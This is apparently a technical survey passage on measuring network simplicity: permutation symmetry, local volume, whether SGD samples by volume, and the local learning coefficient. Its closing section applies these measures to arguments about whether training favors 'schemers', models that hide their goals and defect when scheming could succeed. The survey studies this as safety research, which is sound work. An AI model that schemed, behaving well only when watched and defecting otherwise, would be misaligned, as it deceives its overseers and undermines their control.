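Permuted copies of a network can make one low-loss region look like many. For example, a network with two hidden ReLU units computes |x| with incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, 1). Swapping the units changes the incoming weights to (−1, 1) but leaves the function unchanged. Halfway between the two settings, both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. The straight line between the two copies therefore crosses a region of high loss, called a barrier. Reordering one copy's units to match the other's removes the barrier.

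Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjecture that the straight line between two independently trained SGD solutions probably has no loss barrier once the hidden units of one network are suitably permuted. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) describes the best-known support for this, the Git Re-Basin method of Ainsworth and colleagues, which connected two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 in this way. If the conjecture held generally, the separate low-loss regions that training reaches would be permuted copies of one region, so differences in volume between them could not explain why training finds one function instead of another.

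*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the experiments align only two networks at a time, so they don't show that a single reordering of one network removes the barriers between it and all the others at once. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* reports that in two-layer ReLU networks, the barrier left after alignment shows a double descent as the network gets wider, rather than a steady fall.

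*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a stronger result for linear networks. If the weight matrices are invertible and the hidden layers have at least two units, a zero-loss path, not necessarily straight, connects any two minima after a suitable permutation. The two-weight network has only one hidden unit to permute, so the two branches of its hyperbola stay separate, although flipping the signs of both weights maps one branch to the other.

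In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) removed rescaling and permutation symmetry before comparing minima. They scaled each hidden unit's incoming weights to length one, compensated in the next layer, and matched the units of two networks by the similarity of their weights. They compared solutions from three training methods: ordinary SGD, a variant designed to find flat minima, and SGD from a starting point chosen to produce overfitting. To measure flatness, they changed each weight by a random percentage and recorded how many more training examples the network misclassified.

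The flatter solutions generalized better. After normalization and alignment, they were also closer together than the sharper ones and had lower barriers between them. This pattern was partly hidden in the raw weights. Matching units accounted for most of the reduction in barriers, while normalization mainly changed the distances and the shape of the paths. Pittorino and colleagues suggest that flat solutions lie near the center of a connected structure, with sharper ones branching out from it.

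For VGG16, a deep convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the training error still rose to around 20 percent on the straight path between two of the flattest solutions. A path with one bend, found by retraining the midpoint, stayed below 0.1 percent. So the low-loss region can be connected without being convex, and measuring only along straight lines from one point will miss part of it. The experiments also give only limited evidence linking flatness to generalization, because flatness varied together with the training method, and one method was designed to generalize badly.

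### Local volume around a trained network

Nobody can compute P(f) for a large network by drawing random weights, because almost no draw would behave like the trained network. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead estimate the probability of a region around the trained weights. They call this the local volume.

The region contains every point that can be reached in a straight line from the trained weights without the network's behavior changing too much, so it is star-shaped. Scherlis and Belrose's main measure of change is the average KL divergence between the predictions of the trained and altered networks, usually with a limit of 0.01 nats. They measure the region by its probability under the Gaussian initialization distribution because some weights, such as those from unused pixels, can change without limit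 and make the plain volume infinite.

To estimate plain volume, one picks a random direction u and searches for the distance r(u) at which the divergence reaches the limit. With N weights, the volume is proportional to the average of r(u)ᴺ over all directions. The Gaussian version replaces r(u)ᴺ with an integral of the density along each line.

This average is correct in theory, but with a practical number of samples it almost always gives far too small a volume. A few long directions contribute nearly all the volume, and random sampling misses them. For example, an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with radius 1 along half its axes and 100 along the other half has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, the geometric mean. But the typical distance to the boundary in a random direction is only 1.41, because the direction has a component along the short axes. The estimate is too small by a factor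 of roughly 10^850.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. In large networks, they find these directions using the squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already tracks. Their results are still best read as lower bounds. The chance that an estimate is too high by a factor of 10^m or more is at most 1 in 10^m, so any likely overestimate is negligible when the samples vary over thousands or millions of orders of magnitude, but an estimate could be too low by any factor.

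For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated local volume is 1 in 10^360,000,000. Counting permuted copies hardly changes this estimate, since even a network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 units each would have only about 10^25,676 of them. As a code length, the estimate is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 16 or 32 bits that developers normally use to store one. Either the true volume is much larger than the estimate, or the trained weights are very improbable under the initialization distribution, or both.

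### Local volume along an orbit

Local volume depends on which of several equivalent networks we start from. Rescaling the two-weight network is a linear map, so it turns straight lines into straight lines and carries the star-shaped region around (1, 1) exactly onto the region around (10, 0.1). The two regions have the same area, but the Gaussian density is much lower at (10, 0.1), where the squared norm is 100.01 instead of 2. As the tolerance shrinks toward zero, the ratio of the two local volumes approaches

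e^((100.01 − 2)/2) ≈ 2 × 10²¹.

At a tolerance of 0.01 nats, with normally distributed predictions of variance one, the regions are wide enough to reduce this gap, but the local volume at (10, 0.1) is still at least 300 times smaller. Both settings compute f(x) = x, so local volume fails the orbit test.

A uniform distribution over a very large range of weights would remove the difference in this network, but not in networks whose layers differ in size, because rescaling those networks also changes the region's plain volume. One possible fix is to take the largest local volume over all rescaled copies, much as one can take the smallest norm over an orbit. Scherlis and Belrose estimate local volume only at the weights where training stopped.

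This affects how to interpret Scherlis and Belrose's main experiment, which compares two versions of ConvNeXt, an image classifier, with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally on CIFAR-10 and the other with an extra term that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images. They took this method, called poisoning, from *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2020). Both networks fitted the normal training data, but the poisoned one did worse on new images. By the end of training, it also had the smaller local volume, even when they measured behavior only on normal training images, where the two networks were indistinguishable.

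For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger local volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, when their losses on new images also separated sharply. Scherlis and Belrose explain that poisoning slowed learning at first, and that an undertrained network has a large volume because it has learned little. Pythia 31M's local volume also shrank throughout training. A large local volume can therefore indicate either a simple solution or an unfinished one, so comparing volumes is informative only when the networks fit the data about equally well.

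The final difference between the two classifiers could reflect a more complex function, larger weights (which are less probable under a Gaussian distribution), or both. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it shows that local volume can differ between networks that agree on the training data. Measures based only on training outputs can't distinguish such networks. Scherlis and Belrose hope that estimates of local volume will eventually help detect scheming, but they have not tested this.

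### Whether training samples by volume

P(f) describes untrained networks. It predicts the results of training only if training finds functions roughly in proportion to their probability at initialization. Anyone making a counting argument about schemers needs a similar assumption, because they are inferring what training will find from the number of possibilities.

Scherlis and Belrose separate the two influences. Let A and B be two regions of weight space with low training loss, and μ their probability at initialization. The odds of ending training in A instead of B are

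(μ(A)/μ(B)) × (D(A)/D(B)),

where D is the average factor by which training raises the probability density in a region. If training sampled fairly from all weights that fit equally well, the second ratio would be 1. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, and propose instead that the first ratio matters more than the second. This is one version of the volume hypothesis. Another version, which Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, use, is that most of the weight space that fits the training data also generalizes well. The two can come apart, since training might follow volume closely in a case where most of the volume generalizes badly.

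Mingard and colleagues tested whether training finds each function about as often as random sampling from the networks that fit the data. They used SGD to train a network with two hidden layers a million times to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images, and recorded its labels for 100 test images. Of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible labelings, a few dozen accounted for 90 percent of the SGD runs, and the same few dozen accounted for 90 percent of the probability under random sampling. For these labelings, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.9 percent for SGD and 1.6 percent for random sampling. They found similar correlations for other architectures and optimizers, including Adam.

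Three features of the experiment limit what it shows. Mingard and colleagues couldn't sample random networks directly with 10,000 training images, so they used a Gaussian process, an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. They also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a labeling was close to the product of separate error rates for each image. Much of the agreement may therefore mean only that SGD and random sampling tended to mislabel the same images. The experiment also counts two networks as the same function if they agree on all 100 test images, even if they behave differently on other kinds of input.

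In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested a guess-and-check method, which draws random weights until a network labels every training example correctly. With very few training examples, its test accuracy was comparable to that of SGD. They got similar results with a gradient-free search method, and concluded that good generalization doesn't depend strongly on the optimizer.

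Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed the similar accuracy of SGD and guess-and-check to a poor initialization for SGD. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which gives large output scores. As a result, once the network classifies all the training examples correctly, the loss is already close to zero, the gradients are tiny, and SGD nearly stops. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 small convolutional networks and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initialization, SGD averaged 83.6 percent test accuracy and guess-and-check averaged 82.8 percent. With standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3 percent, while guess-and-check stayed about the same.

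This is strong evidence that function probability alone does not determine what training finds. The networks had no biases, so changing the scale of a layer's initial weights did not change the probability of any labeling, yet SGD improved by almost 13 points. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, it improved nearly all of them, although they already fitted every training example. SGD thus found the functions that generalize best even though they occupied only a small part of the volume.

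Wider networks did better with SGD, but width barely helped guess-and-check, so the benefit of width came from the optimizer. Deeper networks usually did worse with guess-and-check and no better with SGD, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. The experiments were limited to tasks with two classes and at most 32 training examples because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of examples.

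Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that width can make guess-and-check fail completely. Their network has to reconstruct a low-rank matrix from a few measurements, and it represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices. As the hidden layers get wider, guess-and-check becomes no better than ignoring the measurements. With two random weight matrices, for example, each entry of their product is a sum of many independent terms. In a very wide network, the entries therefore behave like independent normal variables, so measuring some of them gives no information about the others. Gradient descent from small initial weights is known to do well on such problems.

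Greater depth has the opposite effect there. For linear networks with normalized Gaussian weights, Alexander and colleagues proved that guess-and-check improves with depth until it generalizes perfectly. A product of many random matrices is typically dominated by a single direction, so random deep networks already tend toward low rank. In image classification, however, Peleg and Hein had found that depth hurts. Whether volume favors good solutions therefore depends on the architecture and on how well its typical functions suit the task.

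Pakman and colleagues asked whether the amount of training data explains the conflicting results. They mention a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues that used larger training sets and found that typical networks with low training loss often generalized as well as SGD solutions or better, although in one case the effect disappeared for wide networks. To study the range in between, Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1, so that volume is simply a count of weight settings. They estimated the count for each combination of training and test accuracy with a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and favors combinations it has rarely visited. The longest runs took almost four weeks. For their basic convolutional network on handwritten digits, the test accuracies were:

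| Training images | Typical random solution | Gradient descent, all examples at each step | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The advantage of gradient training shrank from about 30 percentage points to between 7 and 14. It also shrank in most of Pakman and colleagues' other comparisons, and they conclude that the optimizer matters most when data is scarce, while the architecture matters more as data grows.

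But some of this shrinkage is unavoidable, because all the accuracies rise toward 100 percent. The ratio of the random solutions' error rate to gradient descent's rose with more training images for all three architectures tested on handwritten digits, but fell for all three on pictures of clothing. On digits, the typical random solution made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The results are consistent with a growing role for volume, but they don't establish that random sampling would catch up with gradient descent on large datasets.

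More data also changes which solutions have a large volume. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) ask why training on a small dataset never finds the better solutions that training on a larger one does. They answer that solutions from the small dataset occupy more volume in its loss landscape than the better solutions do. In such a case, volume may correctly predict which function training finds, but the function with the most volume does not generalize best.

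## How fast volume shrinks as the loss tolerance shrinks

In the two-weight network, the part of the low-loss strip between θ1 = 1 and θ1 = 10 has an area of 0.65 at a tolerance of 0.01 and 0.065 at a tolerance of 0.0001. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter divides the area by 10, so the area is proportional to the tolerance raised to the power 1/2. This exponent is called the learning coefficient. A smooth change of coordinates can alter both areas but doesn't change the exponent.

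Sumio Watanabe introduced the learning coefficient in 2001 as part of singular learning theory, which deals with statistical models where many parameter settings give the same predictions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to the neighborhood of a single minimum.

### The exponent and what it measures

Take a small ball around a minimum in which no point has a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum's by less than ε. If the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, then as ε approaches zero

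V(ε) ≈ C·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1).

Here λ is the local learning coefficient, m is a positive integer called the multiplicity, and C is a constant. When m = 1, the logarithm drops out. A lower λ means more volume at small tolerances.

For the loss w1² + w2², the points within the tolerance form a disk of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. In general, a bowl that curves upward in all d directions has λ = d/2. How sharply it curves affects only C.

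The loss w1²·w2⁴ is zero along both axes. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the low-loss region consists of the points with |w1|·w2² < √ε. If |w2| is below ε^(1/4), every value of w1 qualifies. For larger |w2|, |w1| must be below √ε/w2². Adding up the two parts gives

V(ε) = 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2).

The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, this region has an area of 0.76, compared with 0.0003 for the disk.

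The region's description length is −log₂ V(ε) bits plus a constant, so halving an already small loss tolerance ε adds about λ bits. This is one bit for the disk and a quarter of a bit for the second loss. In a bowl, it is half a bit per weight, which matches the earlier bit count.

The learning coefficient λ also appears in two results from Bayesian statistics. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, when m = 1, a sender can transmit n examples using about λ·log n more than the ideal code length. Their code specifies the network to a tolerance proportional to 1/n, because n examples don't justify greater precision. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) cites the matching result for prediction. A Bayesian learner averages over all weight settings according to their probability given the data, and its expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n. In both results,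 λ is the smallest learning coefficient among the weights that fit best. Lau and colleagues suspect that λ plays a similar role for networks trained with SGD, but the proofs cover only Bayesian learning.

### Why smooth changes of coordinates preserve the exponent

Let φ be a map from the weights to new coordinates. Suppose that φ and its inverse are both smooth, and that each point keeps its loss. The proof that λ stays the same has three steps:

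1. φ multiplies the volume of a tiny region by |det Dφ|, where Dφ is its matrix of derivatives. On a small closed ball around the minimum, this factor stays between two positive numbers a and b.
2. The new volume Ṽ(ε) therefore satisfies a·V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ b·V(ε) for every small ε.
3. If the new exponent were higher than the old one, the ratio Ṽ/V would approach zero and fall below a. If it were lower, the ratio would grow beyond b. The exponents must therefore be equal, and the same argument applies to m.

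Only C can change. Rescaling is a map of this kind, so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same λ, as do any two weight settings that a smooth symmetry connects. λ therefore passes the orbit test without requiring a choice of metric, although the volume at any fixed ε can still change.

The proof also covers a change in the distribution over weights, because a positive, smooth density multiplies small volumes by a bounded factor, just as φ does. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) treats the density and φ together by absorbing the determinant into the density. Doubling the product of the two weights' initial standard deviations reduced the odds of x over 3x from 12 to 4.3, but it does not change λ.

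The requirement of a smooth inverse matters. Lau and colleagues consider a model with one weight w between 0 and 1,

f(x) = w⁸·f1(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f2(x),

where f1 is the identity function and f2 is a random lookup table. If f1 is the target, the loss near w = 1 grows with the square of the distance, so λ = 1/2. If f2 is the target, the loss near w = 0 grows like w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16, and the lookup table counts as simpler. But if we describe the same functions with the parameter u = w⁸, both have λ = 1/2. The slope of w⁸ is zero at w = 0, so the inverse is not smooth there and the proof doesn't apply. λ thus passes the coordinate test only for changes that are smooth in both directions.

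Lau and colleagues use the example to show that λ measures how complex a function is for a particular architecture. They also find it contrived, because the weights of a real network seem more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) studies a model whose parameters are source code, in that each one is a probability distribution over the symbols in a program for a universal Turing machine. The paper relates the learning coefficient of this model to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that performs the task. Lau and colleagues think λ might be similarly independent of the model for neural networks, but they leave this open.

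Weights that compute the same function can also have different values of λ when no symmetry connects them. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, give an example with a linear network that multiplies three matrices. Suppose the network has five inputs, hidden layers of three and two units, and one output. It computes the zero function if any one of the matrices is zero. If the other two have full rank, their formulas give λ = 1 when the last matrix is zero, 1.5 when the middle one is, and 2.5 when the first one is. To get one value per function, we can take the smallest λ over all weights that compute it. Watanabe's original coefficient is similarly the smallest λ over all the best-fitting weights.

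### What the invariance costs

In the two-weight network, λ can't tell x from 3x. For small ε, the strip between θ1 = 1 and θ1 = 10 has an area of 2√(2ε)·ln 10 for every positive c, so λ is always 1/2. For c = 0, the low-loss region surrounds both axes. With s = √(2ε), its area within the square from −1 to 1 is

4s·(1 + ln(1/s)).

The exponent of ε is again 1/2, but the extra logarithm makes the multiplicity 2. This difference appears only at the origin. At (1, 0), which also computes the zero function, the multiplicity is 1.

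The probability of the low-loss region under standard normal weights, by contrast, differs clearly between the three functions:

| Function | λ | Highest multiplicity | Probability of a loss below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.28 |
| x | 1/2 | 1 | 0.038 |
| 3x | 1/2 | 1 | 0.003 |

The volumes for x and 3x differ only in C, which is about 12 times as large for x. A change of coordinates or distribution can also alter C, but not λ, because bounded factors don't affect λ. The factor of 12 is bounded too, so λ can't distinguish x from 3x.

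In larger networks, λ does distinguish some functions. Ferry and colleagues quote the general formula for a product of two matrices. For two 10×10 matrices, which have 200 weights, it gives λ = 42 if the product has rank 2 and λ = 50 if it has rank 10. A regular model with 200 weights would have λ = 100. But the formula depends only on the rank, so a rank-10 matrix with nine tiny singular values gets the same λ as one with ten large ones.

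At a realistic tolerance, a difference in C between two networks can outweigh a difference in λ. At ε = 0.01, a difference of 8 in λ changes the volume by a factor of 10¹⁶. The estimated local volume of Pythia 31M is 1 in 10^360,000,000, so it would not be surprising if C differed by that factor between two such networks. Scherlis and Belrose want to compare unrelated networks, so they prefer to estimate the volume itself over a range of tolerances.

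Exact fits also tie if we define λ with the training loss, much as they do under Fisher sharpness. When a large network with one output fits n examples exactly under squared error, we can usually take the n errors as n of the coordinates. The loss is half their mean square, so λ = n/2, whatever the network does on other inputs. The theory avoids this tie by using the population loss, which is the average loss over the data distribution.

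### Data, tolerance and smoothness

With the population loss, λ depends on the data distribution. Consider two copies of the two-weight network side by side, f(x) = u1v1x1 + u2v2x2, with both coefficients nonzero. If both inputs vary independently, λ = 1. If x2 is zero in all the data, the loss doesn't depend on the second coefficient, and λ falls to 1/2. The low-loss region then includes networks with very different coefficients on x2.

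Ferry and colleagues analyze this effect for low-rank adaptation, a common way to fine-tune large models that freezes a weight matrix and adds to it a trained product of two thin matrices, BA. To first order, the update affects the output only through the signals that enter the layer and the sensitivity of the output to that layer. If every relevant low-rank change affects the output on the data, λ is the same as for learning the low-rank matrix directly. If some changes don't, more weight settings fit equally well and λ can be lower. λ therefore depends on the frozen network as well as on the adapted matrices. In experiments on perceptrons and transformers, the directions of change that affect the output differed strongly from layer to layer.

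λ also describes only the limit of zero tolerance. For the loss w1² + 0.000001·w2², λ = 1, because both directions curve upward. But if the weights lie between −1 and 1, w2 is almost free at any tolerance well above one millionth, and the volume shrinks like ε^(1/2). The exponent rises to 1 only below that level. Since n examples correspond to a tolerance of about 1/n, a learner would need around a million examples before the second direction counted. λ gives a curvature of one millionth the same weight as a curvature of 1, and the limit alone doesn't reveal at what tolerance it starts to apply.

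The volume law requires an analytic loss. For the smooth but non-analytic loss e^(−1/w²), the region with loss below ε has width 2/√(ln(1/ε)), which shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε, so no positive λ fits. Networks built from tanh or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, are analytic, but ReLU networks are not. On a finite dataset, a ReLU network is a polynomial in its weights near any point where no unit is at its switching point, so the law applies there. This argument usually doesn't cover the population loss, because it averages over a continuous range of inputs, some of which usually put a unit at its switching point.

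Singular learning theory also assumes that all the best-fitting weights make the same predictions and that the variation in loss between examples meets a certain condition. Both assumptions hold if some setting of the weights reproduces the data distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable these assumptions are for real data.

### Hessian rank and generalization

Muta and Imaizumi connect λ to the Hessian, here of the population loss. They prove that at any local minimum

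rank(H) ≤ 2λ.

The proof uses a smooth change of coordinates to split the loss into a sum of squares over r directions, where r is the rank of the Hessian, and a remainder that depends on the other directions. The squares alone would give λ = r/2. The remainder is never negative, so adding it cannot enlarge the low-loss region or lower λ. In the two-weight network, r and 2λ both equal 1 for every nonzero c. At the origin with c = 0, the Hessian is zero but 2λ is still 1, because the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance along the diagonal, and the Hessian only measures second-order changes.

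Experiments tested the inequality on small networks at several weight settings that each compute the zero function, with λ estimated by sampling. For GELU networks, 2λ was roughly an upper limit on the number of large eigenvalues. For ReLU networks, where the theorem doesn't apply, the results did not clearly support the inequality.

Muta and Imaizumi also derive a generalization bound for weights close to a global minimum of the population loss. The main term in the gap between training loss and population loss is

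96·√(2λLB/n),

where B is the highest possible loss nearby and L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights. A lower λ gives a better guarantee. But the proof first obtains the bound with the Hessian's rank and then replaces the rank with 2λ, which is at least as large. The theorem therefore doesn't show that λ predicts generalization better than the rank does. The guarantee is also weak in practice. Lau and colleagues estimated λ at around 1,000 for a network with 1.9 million weights trained on MNIST. With L = B = 1, the term would fall below 1 only with more than 18 million examples, and MNIST has 60,000 training images.

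### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

λ is known exactly for only a few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for computing it in polynomial models with two parameters. For larger networks, theorists often have only upper bounds. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives bounds for networks with one hidden layer, and the bound in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) grows more slowly than the network's width.

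Lau and colleagues therefore estimate λ by sampling. Suppose we draw weights near the minimum with probability proportional to e^(−tL), where L is the loss and t is a large number. If the volume is proportional to ε^λ, the excess loss of these draws follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/t. Multiplying the average excess loss by t then gives λ. With t = n/log n, the estimate is

λ̂ = (n/log n)·(average loss of the samples − loss at the minimum).

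Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the weights in a direction that reduces the loss on a batch of examples, pulls them back toward the trained weights w*, and adds random noise. The pull, γ(w* − w), keeps the samples near the minimum and replaces the hard edge of the ball in the definition. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that the estimate still converges to λ for suitable values of γ.

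They checked the method on deep linear networks, for which a formula by Miki Aoyagi gives the true learning coefficient. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights, both at weights known to be optimal and at weights that SGD found. They had to tune the sampler separately for each range of network sizes. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared several samplers on deep linear networks, and those that adapt the step size for each weight gave the best estimates.

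### How the estimate depends on coordinates and settings

The pull measures Euclidean distance, so the estimate doesn't inherit the invariance of λ. *Entropic alternatives to initialization* (2021) makes the same point about a similar term in a training objective. In a quadratic bowl, a direction with curvature h contributes

½·th/(th + γ)

to the estimate instead of the correct ½. In the two-weight network with c = 1, let t = 100, which corresponds to about 650 examples, and γ = 100. The estimate is then about 0.33 at (1, 1) and 0.50 at (10, 0.1), although λ is 1/2 at both. With γ = 1, both estimates are close to 1/2. In a large network with curvatures of all sizes, some directions will have th below γ whatever the settings, and the estimate mostly ignores them. Summed over all directions, the formula is half of MacKay's effective dimension, an older measure that counts how many curvatures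 are well above a chosen threshold.

Lau and colleagues rescaled two adjacent layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude and found that the estimator gave the same value up to statistical error. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports the same result. But Lau and colleagues had to set a separate step size for each layer by hand, using the known rescaling factor, because the sampler would otherwise have needed impractically small steps. The test therefore shows that the estimator can be invariant to rescaling when someone supplies the right step sizes. They note that in practice the sampler would have to learn these step sizes, and they did not test other changes of coordinates.

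Other work confirms that the sampler's settings affect the estimate. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) estimated λ for a single trained model while varying only the sampler, and the estimate changed steadily with the logarithm of γ even though the model's true λ was fixed. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) therefore treats the strength of the pull as a choice of scale and recommends reporting estimates at several scales. Ferry and colleagues similarly combine samples at several values of t to correct for finite data.

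Choosing the settings still takes judgment. Steps that are too small cause underestimates because the sampler doesn't spread out in time, while steps that are too large cause overestimates or make the sampler diverge. A strong pull outweighs the loss, but a weak one can let the sampler move to parameters with lower loss, which makes the estimate negative. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes searching over step size, t and γ until the sampling looked healthy at every selected checkpoint, and leaves testing the robustness of this procedure to future work. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adds that comparisons between models trained in different ways should use one fixed loss function.

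### Learning rate, batch size and momentum

In their main experiment on real data, Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and varied one training setting at a time, with five random seeds for each value. Learning rates ranged from 0.005 to 0.2, batch sizes from 16 to 1,024 and momentum from 0 to 0.9. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower estimated λ and higher test accuracy. Most runs reached a training loss near zero, so training loss alone could not have distinguished them. Stronger weight decay was also associated with lower estimates of λ.

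The true λ of these networks is unknown, so the results show only how the estimates compare. Using the same sampler settings within each set of runs makes the comparison fair in one sense, but those settings also make the estimates sensitive to ordinary curvature. For the learning-rate runs, the sampler took 3,000 steps with a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷. If the loss were a quadratic bowl, a direction with curvature 1 would by then contribute over 90 percent of its full 1/2 to the estimate, compared with less than 25 percent for curvature 0.1 and less than 3 percent for curvature 0.01. Lower curvature would therefore lower the estimate even if λ stayed the same.

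The ResNet results may therefore reflect the link between higher learning rates and lower sharpness that Andriushchenko and colleagues found, rather than a change in λ. Measuring the same networks with much longer sampling runs and several values of γ would help distinguish the two explanations.

### A slope of half the parameter count

Scherlis and Belrose's local volume gives another way to estimate the exponent. They varied the tolerance for Pythia 31M, measuring it as KL divergence from the trained network's predictions instead of as loss. The estimated volume followed a power law with an exponent of about N/2, where N is the number of weights. The image classifier ConvNeXt gave a similar result for tolerances between 0.00001 and 0.01 nats. A bowl that curves upward in every direction has an exponent of N/2. Langevin sampling usually gives estimates of λ far lower than N/2, as it did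 for the MNIST network.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest two reasons for the contrast. Keeping the predictions fixed is a stricter requirement than keeping the loss low, so fewer directions are free. Their Gaussian distribution over the weights also limits how much flat directions can contribute. Still, the true exponent for the KL divergence must be below N/2 in any network with continuous symmetries, because moving along a symmetry's orbit doesn't change the predictions.

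Their sampling method may be a third reason. Along almost any random line through the trained weights, the divergence grows with the square of the distance at first. The distance r at which it reaches the tolerance ε is then proportional to √ε, so r^N is proportional to ε^(N/2). Only the rare long directions that random sampling misses can give the true volume a lower exponent. In the two-weight network, sampling a few random directions from (1, 1) would give an estimated area proportional to ε, while the true area is proportional to √ε. The estimated slope could therefore be N/2 for a large network whatever its true exponent.

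## What each measure could support about learned goals

To argue from one of these measures, M, that training favors schemers, one needs three premises:

1. M is well defined.
2. Among networks that fit the training data, training favors those with low M. (For volume, M is the negative logarithm of the probability, so a low M means a large volume.)
3. Networks with a schemer's goal have lower M than networks with the intended goal.

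If all three premises hold, training favors schemers, other things being equal. Replacing "lower" with "higher" in the third premise gives the opposite conclusion. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, briefly make an argument of this kind. They say that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle cues that scheming could succeed. Here M is the function's sensitivity to its inputs, which depends on how one represents the inputs. Their third premise is also doubtful, because any competent language model has to respond sharply to small cues, such as the word "not".

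### Carlsmith's notions of simplicity

Carlsmith distinguishes three things people can mean when they call a model simple. Re-writing simplicity, which he takes from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, is measured by the length of the program needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, so it depends on the choice of language. Parameter simplicity is measured by the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Trivial simplicity means only high prior probability. If schemers are simple only in the trivial sense, their simplicity can't explain why training would produce them.

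Carlsmith mostly works with parameter simplicity because training has a limited supply of parameters. A simpler algorithm leaves more of them for other tasks, which can raise the model's reward. This gives some support to the second premise. He leaves open how to measure parameter simplicity. One option is to count nonzero weights. Rescaling and permutation preserve this count, but rotations of an attention head can change it. For example, the query vector (1, 0) has one nonzero entry, but two after a 45-degree rotation.

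The learning coefficient λ is a better candidate. 2λ equals the number of parameters if every parameter matters, and is lower when some directions are free. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes simplicity in singular learning theory as a smaller λ rather than fewer parameters.

Carlsmith also estimates how many parameters a schemer's goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1 percent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept takes about a million parameters, so leaving one out saves at most a millionth of the model. But a schemer needs these concepts too, because it has to understand what its developers want. It can save parameters only on the part that turns a concept into a goal, which Carlsmith compares to a pointer to an entry in a database. Even with 2⁵⁰ concepts, the average pointer needs at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit,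 that is 50 parameters, a negligible share of a trillion.

The same 50-bit saving that is trivial on one measure could be decisive if simplicity means probability at initialization. Each bit then doubles the odds, so 50 bits would make the schemer about 10¹⁵ times as likely as the alternative. But this advantage could easily disappear, because a schemer has to reason about when to behave well and when to defect. If this reasoning took 60 extra bits, the odds would favor the intended goal by about 1,000 to 1. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith says that the extra reasoning seems more important to him than the simpler goals.

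Existing tools could not measure volume accurately enough to settle the matter. The estimated local volume of Pythia 31M corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, so detecting a difference of 50 bits would require an accuracy of about one part in 24 million. The volume estimates can be too small by far more than 50 bits.

### What a counting argument counts

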